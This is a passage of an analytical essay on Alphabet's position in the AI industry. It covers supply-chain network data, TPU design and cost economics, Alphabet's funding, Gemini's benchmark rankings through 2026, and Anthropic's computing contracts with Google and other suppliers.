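Akimitsu's table shows which inputs have few suppliers, but not whether the same company appears in several rows. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) instead counted relationships between organisations. They collected more than 13,000 public documents about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract investments, supply deals, partnerships and other ties. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

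Google came first by the number of links, with 1,345 to Nvidia's 1,163 and Microsoft's 1,031. It also came first on betweenness, a measure of how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others. Cen and colleagues then divided the network into clusters and counted each organisation's links to other clusters:

| Type of link | Google | Highest other organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 46 | Nvidia, 165 |
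| Models | 177 | OpenAI, 213 |
| Data | 67 | OpenAI, 40 |
| All types | 574 | OpenAI, 496 |

Google is well behind Nvidia in computing and somewhat behind OpenAI in models, but it leads overall because it has many links of every type.

Still, counting links measures power only roughly, because a minor partnership counts as much as a contract worth billions and the researchers could not see private deals. They also searched separately for DeepMind and Google AI, then combined the two under Google, which probably raised Google's total. TSMC ranked furthest upstream on another measure, of who supplies whom, which fits Akimitsu's account.

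### What governments can do

A government can fine Alphabet, order it to change a product, demand its documents and compel it to hand over data. Alphabet can lobby, appeal or threaten to leave the country, but it has no comparable powers over a government. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this argument to international networks, in work that Akimitsu draws on. A state with legal authority over the central points of a network can shut its adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect") and gather information from whatever passes through those points (the "panopticon effect").

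Even Nvidia, the dominant chip company, needs permission for some of its largest sales. Cen and colleagues report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2026, but the plan depended on Nvidia being allowed to sell a particular model in China. They also report that Britain's competition authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in 2025, covering AI Overviews and AI Mode, so that the regulator could consider stricter rules.

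The argument works best for large states. The United States has authority over Alphabet's headquarters and most of its senior managers, and the European Union can set conditions for a market the company would be very reluctant to lose. A small country whose schools and ministries depend on Gmail and Android has the same legal right to regulate, but it may not be able to sustain a long dispute. Governments are customers as well as regulators. In Cen and colleagues' supply rankings, American federal agencies and the US military are near the bottom, among the organisations that mostly receive what others provide.

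Government control may also do little to reassure citizens. If a state can compel Alphabet to hand over their mail, searches and locations, the company's combined holdings increase what that state can know about them.

### Where the four arguments conflict

The efficiency argument is hard to reconcile with the competition argument. If owning every layer makes AI much cheaper, companies with only a model will eventually fall behind or have to buy from Google. If the savings are small, those companies can keep up, but then the public would lose little from a break-up. Google's executives can partly answer this by pointing out that rivals can buy TPUs too. Shan and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Oracle as customers. But the more these companies save by using Google's chips, the more they would lose if Google stopped supplying them.

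Competition among AI developers does nothing to ease the chokepoints at TSMC and ASML, since all the leading American developers ultimately rely on both companies. But Google claims that its volume gets it better terms, which suggests that these suppliers do not fully control the terms it gets. Akimitsu accepts that a supplier with a high market share may be unable to raise its prices if the buyer is also powerful.

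People who make the arguments about chokepoints and governments concede the most to the critics, because they accept that power over AI is concentrated and dispute only who has it. They also partly disagree with each other. A government can block exports of lithography machines, but as Akimitsu puts it, a merger review cannot "compel a second firm into existence". A state may therefore have full legal authority over a company and still depend on it, which is close to what the critics say about Alphabet.

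### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between Alphabet's critics and the people who make these four arguments comes down to six questions of fact:

1. How much do the chips, cloud, models and products strengthen one another, and could separate companies get the same benefits by contract?
2. Could the AI companies that buy computing from Google move elsewhere, and could Google afford to cut them off?
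3. How often do people keep the search engine or AI assistant that comes preset, when a rival is easy to find?
4. Would a change to Google's search results or AI answers alter what people believe or how they vote?
5. What can Alphabet do with data from many products that a rival with one good source of data cannot?
6. Who can direct Alphabet, who can stop it, and how long would that take?

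## Do the chips, cloud, models and products strengthen one another?

Google started designing its own chips because of voice search. In 2013 its engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres to recognise their speech. Google instead built a specialised chip, the TPU. It was using the first TPUs in 2015, about three years before outside customers could rent one.

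Alphabet's layers can help one another in four main ways. The products guarantee demand for the chips, the chips make the models cheaper to train and run, advertising profits pay for expansion, and use of the products helps improve the models. Owning every layer evidently helps Alphabet, but it does not guarantee the best model. Although Alphabet had all these advantages throughout 2026, Gemini fell from first place in a leading ranking to eighth or ninth, returned to first, and lost the lead again within three weeks.

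### Chips built for neural networks

Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices. A GPU, originally designed for computer graphics, divides this work among thousands of small processors that can also do many other kinds of calculation. Because of that flexibility, the processors spend much of their time and electricity fetching numbers from memory and writing results back.

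A TPU gives up some flexibility. Its core is a grid of simple multipliers, each wired to its neighbours. One matrix stays in place in the grid while the other moves across it, and each multiplier adds its product to a running total and passes the total on. Multiplying two 256-by-256 matrices takes 256³, or about 16.8 million, multiplications. A processor that fetched both numbers from memory each time would make about 33.6 million reads. The grid reads each number only once, for a total of about 131,000 reads. Nvidia's recent GPUs contain units that work on a similar principle and keep more data nearby, so the gap between them and a TPU is much smaller than this comparison suggests.

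Chip designers also have to guess what models will look like when the chip is ready, usually two or three years later. It helps if the people who build the models work at the same company. Google's AI researchers found, for example, that neural networks work quite well with imprecise numbers as long as the numbers can be very large or very small. They devised a 16-bit number format that has the range of a 32-bit format but takes half the memory, and Google built it into its second TPU. Nvidia adopted the same format in 2020, so Google had this advantage for only a few years.

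For its 2026 generation of TPUs, Google designed separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i), with networks and storage to match. Earlier TPUs mostly combined the two jobs. In training, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest, so the system regularly saves a copy of the half-trained model. In inference, the model generates its answer one token at a time and must read through its stored numbers for each, so the speed of memory and of the connections between chips matters more than the speed of arithmetic. According to TechInsights' *Google Cloud Next '26* (2026), a short summary by a chip analysis firm, Google prioritized keeping chips busy and moving data quickly over peak calculating speed.

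Separate companies can also design chips and models together. Anthropic has worked with Amazon's engineers on Amazon's Trainium chips, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was designing a chip with Broadcom, an American semiconductor company. Common ownership probably helps most by making it easier to share secrets. A developer would be wary of telling a chip supplier that sells a rival model what its own unreleased models need, but DeepMind has no such reason to withhold that information from Google's chip designers.

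### What Google saves by making its own

An example with invented figures illustrates the savings from owning both chips and data centres. Suppose an AI chip costs $10,000 to manufacture. An independent vendor with a gross margin of 75 percent, roughly what Nvidia has reported in recent years, sells it for $40,000. Housing, connecting and powering the chip over its working life costs another $20,000. A cloud company that buys the chip and wants an operating margin of 36 percent must then charge $60,000 ÷ 0.64, or $93,750, for the chip's lifetime of work. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's operating margin was 36.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

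Google doesn't pay a chip vendor's or cloud provider's profit margin. It still pays the companies that help design and make its chips, which in this example comes to $15,000 per finished chip. Assuming a new generation costs $3 billion to design and Google makes a million chips, design adds another $3,000 per chip.

| Cost over the chip's life | AI developer renting from a cloud | Cloud company using the vendor's chip | Google using its own chip |
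|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $40,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Share of design cost | in the price | in the price | $3,000 |
| Building, network, power | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cloud's margin | $33,750 | none | none |
| Total | $93,750 | $60,000 | $38,000 |

Google's cost is about two fifths of the renter's, and $33,750 of the $55,750 difference comes from owning the data centre. Microsoft and Amazon also own data centres and have their own chips, so Google's advantage over them is much smaller than its advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic.

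In this example, the savings also depend on volume. If Google made only 100,000 chips, the design cost would be $30,000 each and the total $65,000, which is more than a cloud company pays using the vendor's chip. Each TPU saves $25,000 on the purchase, so Google has to make 120,000 of them to recover the $3 billion design cost. Search and YouTube need a great deal of computing every day, so Google could count on using that many before it had any outside customers. This internal demand mattered most in the early years. Outside demand is now large enough that an independent chip company with a few big contracts could probably reach the same volume.

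Google needs several suppliers besides TSMC to produce a TPU. Broadcom helps turn Google's design into a chip that a factory can make and supplies the circuits that connect chips to one another. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory. Each supplier takes a margin, and a shortage at any of them limits how many TPUs Google can get at any price. Google needs the same kinds of parts as Intel, which makes its own processors and reported in late 2026 that it could not ship enough because packaging, memory and other parts were scarce (EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026)).

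Google also buys chips from Nvidia, because many cloud customers have written their software for them. In July, Pichai listed Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, alongside TPUs among Google Cloud's offerings. Google pays Nvidia's profit margin on those chips, as other buyers do.

### Whose money pays for the data centres

Critics describe a loop in which search profits pay for AI, but this has become a less complete account of Alphabet's funding as its spending has grown. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24.0 billion a year earlier. The segment that contains Search and YouTube made an operating profit of $39.2 billion. Investment equaled 121 percent of the $42.3 billion in cash that the whole company's operations brought in, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet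 borrowed $28.7 billion during the quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. In June it had announced a share sale of $84.8 billion, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway.

This quarter may be misleading, however, because it included unusually large payments for taxes, stock and other items. Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's operations produced $127.1 billion in cash, enough to cover about 96 percent of the $132.0 billion it invested. The technology analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, wrote that Alphabet now pays for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". That is an exaggeration on the nine-month figures, but it may soon be closer to the truth. To reach its 2026 investment target of $195 billion to $205 billion, Alphabet has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the last quarter, and it expects to invest about $300 billion in 2027.

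Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars without owning a search engine, so outside investors will fund AI on this scale without search profits. Alphabet's profits mainly give it cheaper and more dependable funding. A developer that relies on investors has to persuade them again every year or so. Alphabet could continue for some time even if nobody wanted its shares, though it would have to spend at a lower rate.

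Alphabet can fund its AI with search profits only as long as Search holds up. Search revenue grew by 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. Some investors fear that the AI those profits paid for is now reducing them by replacing searches that used to carry advertisements. Alphabet's share price fell by more than 11 percent in the hours after the company published its October results.

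### What people's use teaches the models

When users rephrase a question, press the thumbs-down button or delete a suggested line of code, they show the developer that an answer failed. The developer can train the next model on these cases, or use them to build a second model that predicts which answers people will like and scores the first model's attempts. More use should therefore lead to better models, and Google's models are heavily used. The Gemini app has a billion users, and by October other companies' software was sending the models nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times as much as a year earlier (Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

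The record for 2026 suggests that reaching more consumers does fairly little to strengthen Google's models. The Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 to 950 million in July 2026, even as Google's models fell behind. Anthropic reaches far fewer consumers but was ahead in coding, which Pichai named in July as one of Google's weak areas.

One likely reason is that feedback differs in quality. A programmer's correction is specific, and a computer can often test whether the corrected code works, while a thumbs-down on a dinner recipe carries much less information. Also, since 9 October free accounts have had only Flash-Lite, the smallest model in the app, so Google's largest group of users can give it little feedback on its best models.

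The products seem much better at bringing people to the models. The measurement firm Comscore estimated that Gemini's share of Americans' chatbot prompts rose from 17 percent in January 2026 to 30 percent in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 percent. Comscore did not publish its sample size, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the trend is right, Gemini's share of use grew in roughly the same months that it fell in the rankings.

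### How common ownership can hold a product back

A product team that must use its own company's AI model cannot switch when a rival's model suits it better. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weighs this loss against the gains from integration in a two-period mathematical model. A developer sells access to an AI model, and another company, the deployer, adapts it into an application. In the second period, a rival developer offers another model.

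The deployer earns θ for each unit of use, pays the developer a licence fee of w, and chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better application, and use rises in step with it. The effort costs cQ²/(1 + η), where η stands for openness: how much documentation, tooling and access the developer provides. The deployer's profit is

(θ − w)Q − cQ²/(1 + η),

which is highest when Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/2c. If one company owns both businesses the fee disappears, and the best effort rises to (1 + η)θ/2c. With values that Xu and colleagues use for illustration (θ = 5, c = 1, w = 2.5 and η = 1.5), effort in the first period doubles from 3.1 to 6.3.

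In the second period a separate deployer can move to the rival, which charges a low fee of 0.5. The rival's model is also cheap to adapt, partly because the deployer can reuse tools that the first developer published. An integrated company has to stay with its own model, but it has learned from using it. A number k measures how much a period of use teaches, and the cost of adapting the same model again is divided by 1 + kQ, where Q is the first period's effort. Their formulas give these results for three values of k:

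| Strength of learning (k) | Separate companies: effort in periods 1 and 2 | One company: effort in periods 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1, then 14.1 | 6.3, then 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.1, then 14.1 | 6.3, then 10.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.7, then 7.5 | 6.3, then 14.1 |

When learning is weak, users do better with separate companies because the deployer switches developers. When the strength of learning is 0.2, the developer wants to keep the deployer, so it restricts openness to make leaving harder. Effort then falls in both periods, and users get a better application in both periods if a single company owns the developer and the deployer.

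Google resembles the integrated company in some ways. Search and the Gemini app run on Gemini, and their engineers presumably know its behavior very well. But Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are about equally capable and differ only in how easy they are to adapt. If a rival's model is plainly better, as several were in the summer of 2026, being tied to its own model hurts the integrated company more than the table suggests.

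Two things made that less of a problem for Google. First, Google Cloud sells its business customers access to Claude as well as Gemini. This fits an extension of the theoretical model in which the integrated company may use the rival for some of its work, and users lose less. Second, most searches do not need the most capable model, as The Decoder pointed out in July, when Pichai said that demand for the Flash models was strong. Search could therefore wait for Gemini to catch up, which a company selling only models could not do.

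### How Gemini fell behind

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines about ten benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 50, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, practically a tie (The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead by four points, and running the tests on it cost less than half as much as on its rivals (The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

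After that, Google released no new large model for seven months. It said in July that it was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro, but never released it. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted in early September that there was still no sign of a flagship model.

By then Google had changed the leadership of its laboratory, DeepMind. On 5 August Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had led it since, gave up its day-to-day management, and its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. Jeff Dean, who had started the TPU programme and helped lead Gemini, left to found a company, Discovery Loop, with three other senior researchers.

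Two days later the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published the harshest judgement of Google's position, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (GCP is Google Cloud). Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) ranked Gemini eighth or ninth and wrote that DeepMind's odds of reaching the frontier again had "dropped to zero". They blamed a slow and timid bureaucracy. DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, they wrote, but Google would not release it for fear of disrupting its main business. They also pointed to the loss of researchers. Some of these researchers, they wrote, raise money for their own companies, partly from Alphabet's venture fund, and spend it on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Alphabet can then profit from a departure that weakens Gemini.

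### DeepMind and Cloud want the same chips

Kan and colleagues gave a dispute over computing power as the third cause. DeepMind wanted TPUs to train Gemini, Google Cloud wanted to sell them, and they thought Cloud's head, Thomas Kurian, had won. They estimated that Google would sell more than a fifth of all the TPUs it shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, in addition to the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rents. Meta and SpaceX also sell spare computing power, but on terms that let them take it back for their own researchers. Kan and colleagues wrote that Google had signed long contracts that leave DeepMind no hope of getting the chips back.

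Kan and colleagues estimated that Gemini was bringing in $12 billion a year in mid-2026, and they expected Cloud to be selling close to $200 billion a year in TPUs and AI computing to other companies by the end of 2027. Their firm sells such forecasts to investors, and the second one is a long way off, but the direction is plausible.

In the cost example, a TPU costs Google $38,000 over its life, but if a customer would pay $93,750 for the same work, Alphabet gives up $93,750 by letting DeepMind use it. When chips are plentiful, the lower figure matters and Gemini has a large advantage. When they are scarce, as Pichai said they were in July, the higher figure matters because customers are waiting for every chip. Gemini then has to be worth as much to Alphabet as Claude is to Anthropic, or Alphabet's managers have to favour it for reasons that don't appear in this year's accounts.

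Pichai told investors that Alphabet's chips, cloud, models and products would strengthen one another. Google has not published how it divides its chips, so outsiders can judge this claim mainly by results.

### Gemini 4 and the forecast

Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and it tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Google was again one of the top three laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon took first place outright, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By 18 November Anthropic and OpenAI had released better models, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, third.

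| 2026 | Google's leading model | Place on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Pro | Third, 2 points behind GPT-5.2 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First, by 4 points |
| August | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Eighth or ninth, by Kan and colleagues' count |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |

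Rankings can be compared over time, but scores can't, because the tests change. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some tests in September because they had become too easy for models, and changed the tests again in October. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 points in February but only 30 on the September version.

A different kind of ranking also indicates that Google had caught up. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. In the week to 15 November, Carbon came first and Argon second, with a gap too small to separate them (IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026)). These votes measure preference, which does not always match ability, and new models appear only after collecting enough votes.

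SemiAnalysis's forecast was therefore wrong within twelve weeks. It described the summer accurately, and Carbon led only briefly, but Carbon did reach the frontier, because it ranked first. Kan and colleagues had considered and dismissed the possibility that new leaders would turn DeepMind around. The new leaders cannot take all the credit, because Google had begun training Gemini 4 by 22 July, two weeks before they took over. Pichai said then that the next generation of models needed "much larger base models", according to The Decoder. Google was able to abandon one flagship and train a larger one in the same summer, and its own chips and cash surely made that easier.

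Search may also have influenced what Gemini 4 is good at. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model invents an answer when it does not know the right one. The rate was 11 percent for Carbon and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Google shows AI answers above its search results, so it has more reason than most companies to train its models not to invent answers, though it has not said that this explains Carbon's lower rate.

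Cheap chips have had a less clear effect on what customers pay. At standard prices, an Intelligence Index task cost $7.76 with Google's Carbon, $10.04 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $6.25 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, even though OpenAI rents much of its computing. Neon brought Google's figure down to $6.44. On coding work, Neon scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 at less than half the cost.

Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, because each developer chooses its profit margin and how long its model can reason. In the September tests, Argon produced 62,000 tokens for an average task, while GPT-6 Astra produced 27,000 and scored the same. Google may be using some of what it saves on each chip to pay for the extra computing its models need to match their rivals.

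## What hold does Alphabet have over the AI companies it supplies?

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models overtook Gemini 4 in November 2026, both get some of their computing from Google. So does Meta, which trains its own models and competes with Google for advertising. A supplier in this position might be able to slow its rivals, learn their plans, or make them reluctant to oppose it. Most contracts for AI computing are secret, but Anthropic had to disclose the main terms of its own before selling shares to the public, so the best evidence is about Anthropic.

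### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Three of the commitments in it involve TPUs:

| Commitment | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| TPU systems leased through Broadcom | Five-year leases | $161.2 billion |
| Minimum spending with Google Cloud | To July 2033 | $114.5 billion |
| Further TPU capacity from Google and others | 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion (estimate) |
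| Total | | $401–426 billion |

Michael Parekh (2026), in *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, put the sum at roughly $400 billion, about half of Anthropic's nearly $800 billion in computing commitments. But not all of this is owed to Google for TPUs. Anthropic does not say how much of the Google Cloud commitment is for TPUs, and Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia chips and sells storage. The leases are with Broadcom, not Google. The last amount depends on prices and on how much capacity arrives, and Google is only one of the providers.

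"About half" is probably too high as well. A week later Anthropic raised the Google Cloud minimum to $121.3 billion and put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That total appears to exclude the estimate for 2028–2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. The two firm commitments come to $282.5 billion, a little under a third of the total. Adding the estimate to both figures raises the share to about 40 percent.

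Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion on Google Cloud services by 2033 "regardless of actual usage", and must pay Google any shortfall, subject to some adjustments. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can leave early only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic has similar agreements with Amazon, for at least $110.0 billion, and with Microsoft, for at least $44.9 billion.

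Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average $16.5 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding it Up* that this is about 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue. It is also about two fifths of Anthropic's annual computing costs at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Actual payments will vary from year to year, but a break between the companies would clearly hurt Anthropic more.

### Google's other customers

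OpenAI depends on Google much less. It has signed computing contracts worth $730.4 billion, about three quarters of them with Oracle and Microsoft (AIStockWire, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026). In October 2026 a source told Bloomberg that OpenAI intended to buy TPUs, but the final terms were not known (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out*, 2026). OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead work on making its most advanced models run well on TPUs, which suggests more than a trial.

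OpenAI may gain from the plan even if it buys few chips, because a second supplier can help it bargain with the first. When OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, Parekh recalls, Nvidia quickly offered it a new deal, and OpenAI then said that it had no current plans to use TPUs. In this case, Google's entry into the chip market reduced OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia.

Meta's position is harder to judge. Kan and colleagues estimated in August that Google had committed to rent many hundreds of thousands of additional TPUs to Anthropic and Meta over the next six quarters, but gave no separate figure for Meta.

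Oracle (2026) announced in October that some customers will be able to get TPUs from its cloud from 2027. Oracle is buying the chips itself, Parekh reports, so its customers will not need a contract with Google Cloud. Oracle will still have to buy any additional chips from Google, however. How much the deal loosens Google's hold also depends on the number of chips and their price, neither of which the companies have disclosed (EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026)).

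Google Cloud already sold Claude, and in October OpenAI said it would make its most advanced models available on Google Cloud too (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips, The Information Reports* (2026)). According to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026), Anthropic pays fees to cloud companies on nearly half of its sales. Google could presumably raise its fee or give Gemini a better place in its catalogue, but Amazon and Microsoft also sell Claude, and Anthropic sells it directly.

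### Shares, loans and guarantees

Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares and promised up to $20 billion in further financing through December 2030. Anthropic can draw that money only if it meets revenue targets and satisfies conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies. Google can postpone the part tied to revenue if Anthropic misses those targets, though Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

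Google's shares in Anthropic give it very little formal control. They carry no vote except where the law requires one, and the agreements limit Google to 14.99 percent of the company, although Google can waive this limit. Google also had an option to buy $10 billion of non-voting shares at the public offering price (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026)). Using the option would reduce the promised financing by up to $10 billion.

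An investor can also have influence through money it has not yet paid, because a young company that would run out of cash without the next instalment has to listen to the investor. Anthropic was not in that position in 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against $69.8 billion of commitments due over the following year. The $20 billion Google has yet to pay would matter much more if Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, and Google could hold some of it back in that case.

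Alphabet has also promised to pay up to $98.5 billion if other companies fail to meet their obligations on data centres and power equipment (Rijo). In August 2025, for example, Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of what Fluidstack, a small cloud company, owed to the data centre owner TeraWulf, and received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return. Lenders would hesitate to finance a large building for a little-known tenant, but Alphabet's guarantee makes the loan much safer. Alphabet can thus use its financial strength from advertising to help get data centres built for its chips. This is a fairly clear effect of combining the businesses, since a chip company without such profits would find it harder to give guarantees on this scale. Nvidia is also able to do so, and in August 2026 it agreed to provide over $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio.

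### Price and renewal

Google could charge a rival so much for computing that the rival cannot match Gemini's prices, which competition lawyers call a margin squeeze. Anthropic blacked out the price of each block of chips in its contracts, so outsiders cannot compare those prices with what the chips cost Google. Kan and colleagues estimate that Google earns a slightly lower operating margin on the TPU systems it sells than on the rest of its cloud business. If they are right, Google is not charging its largest TPU customer unusually high prices.

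A contract protects the customer from price increases until it ends. After that, the most Google can charge depends on what it would cost the customer to leave. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 TPUs for $10,000 each a year, and equivalent chips elsewhere cost $12,000. Rewriting its software for those chips would cost $300 million. Over a new three-year contract, that is $100 million a year, or $1,000 per chip. Google could raise its price to $13,000 before the developer would save money by leaving.

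If the developer's software already runs on the other chips, the limit falls to $12,000. But if a shortage raises the price elsewhere to $18,000, the limit rises to at least $18,000, however flexible the software is. Being able to use several kinds of chip therefore protects a developer well in normal times, but not very well when every kind is scarce.

Google can set new terms whenever Anthropic needs more from it, even before their existing contracts expire. Anthropic's agreement with Google Cloud lasts until 2033, and its five-year lease of a TPU system runs from 2027 to 2032. But Anthropic's needs are growing so fast that it is negotiating most of the time. The companies signed the cloud agreement in March 2026 and were still amending it in October.

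### Delivery when chips are scarce

Google puts its own frontier models first when it allocates its TPUs, so it might deliver a customer's full order some months late.

Running short of computing capacity can be expensive for an AI company. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than similar capacity bought years ahead. That spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic did not blame Google, and its revenue had grown by almost half in three months, so it may have needed more capacity than anyone had planned for. But if Google delivered capacity late, Anthropic would have to buy in the same expensive market.

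Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft agreement for which Microsoft has not delivered capacity. Zinner reports no such right in the Google agreement, under which Anthropic would have to show a serious breach or rely on adjustments to the minimum.

Broadcom also has some control over delivery. It is to supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*), but only if Anthropic continues to do well commercially (Particle.news, *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*). Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent it is owed as loans at 9 percent interest, rising to 13 percent in what the contract calls a "Breach Period". At 9 percent, compounded quarterly, a dollar of unpaid rent grows to $1.56 in five years. If Anthropic got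 into difficulty, it would have to negotiate with Broadcom as well as Google.

### What Google can learn about its rivals

A cloud provider knows months in advance how much capacity a customer wants, when and on which chips. A provider that also competes with the customer could use this to guess when the customer's next model will be ready and roughly how large it will be. A developer that wants the best performance from TPUs also has to discuss its models' needs with Google's engineers.

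Contracts of this kind normally contain confidentiality clauses, but outsiders have no good way to check how well Google separates its cloud staff from its model builders. Kurian has said that some cloud staff sit beside the DeepMind team. That does not mean anyone passes on Anthropic's plans, but the two groups are close enough that it matters whether Google keeps them separate.

Of the ways Google could use its position, passing customer information from Cloud to DeepMind would be the hardest to detect. Anthropic would soon notice a higher price or a missing delivery, but it might never learn that DeepMind had moved a release forward by two weeks because of something a colleague in Cloud mentioned.

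### Cutting a customer off

Companies sometimes refuse to supply a rival or an unpopular customer. In June 2025 Anthropic itself cut off most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud division stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, because of violent posts. Parler was offline for about a month. Both customers were small and could do little in the short term.

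Google would find it harder to do the same to Anthropic. It would give up one of its largest contracts, risk a lawsuit and reduce the value of its own Anthropic shares. Other customers would also wonder whether they were next. Anthropic's exit rights are public, but Zinner does not report the grounds on which Google could suspend service or end the agreement.

Another of Anthropic's suppliers can end its contract much more easily than Google can. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based computing capacity from SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes the competing Grok models. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. The payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month, more than twice the monthly average of the Google minimum. SpaceX could therefore withdraw more computing from Anthropic than Google could, sooner and with less legal risk, even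 though it doesn't own a search engine or a phone operating system.

### What holds Google back

Google could not physically remove many of the chips that Anthropic uses, because it sells complete TPU systems to financing companies, whose data centres then serve customers such as Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI traced roughly $35 billion of debt raised to buy such systems for Anthropic, with more than a gigawatt of capacity. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would cover much of the debt under certain conditions. These machines would keep running during a dispute with Google, but Anthropic would presumably still want Google's software updates and would need Google for the next generation of TPUs.

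Anthropic also spreads its work over Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It says in its prospectus that it manages them "as a single, fungible pool". A prospectus is meant to attract investors, but a company can be sued for misleading them. According to Anthropic, Amazon was still its main cloud provider and training partner in April 2026. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

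This weakens FitzGerald's argument that software written for TPUs traps the customer, at least for a company with Anthropic's engineers. A smaller developer that has written everything for one chip would probably find it harder to switch. Anthropic's main difficulty would be finding enough chips of any kind.

Google depends on Anthropic too. Anthropic's minimum cloud commitment equals about a fifth of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog. Kan and colleagues estimated in August that orders for TPU systems added more than $150 billion to the backlog, and they gave Anthropic as their only example of a customer for these systems. If most of those orders are for Anthropic, one customer accounts for nearly half of the backlog. Zinner points out that a right to payment does not guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. Alphabet has also made long-term commitments to buy chips and electricity, so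 it needs its customers to succeed.

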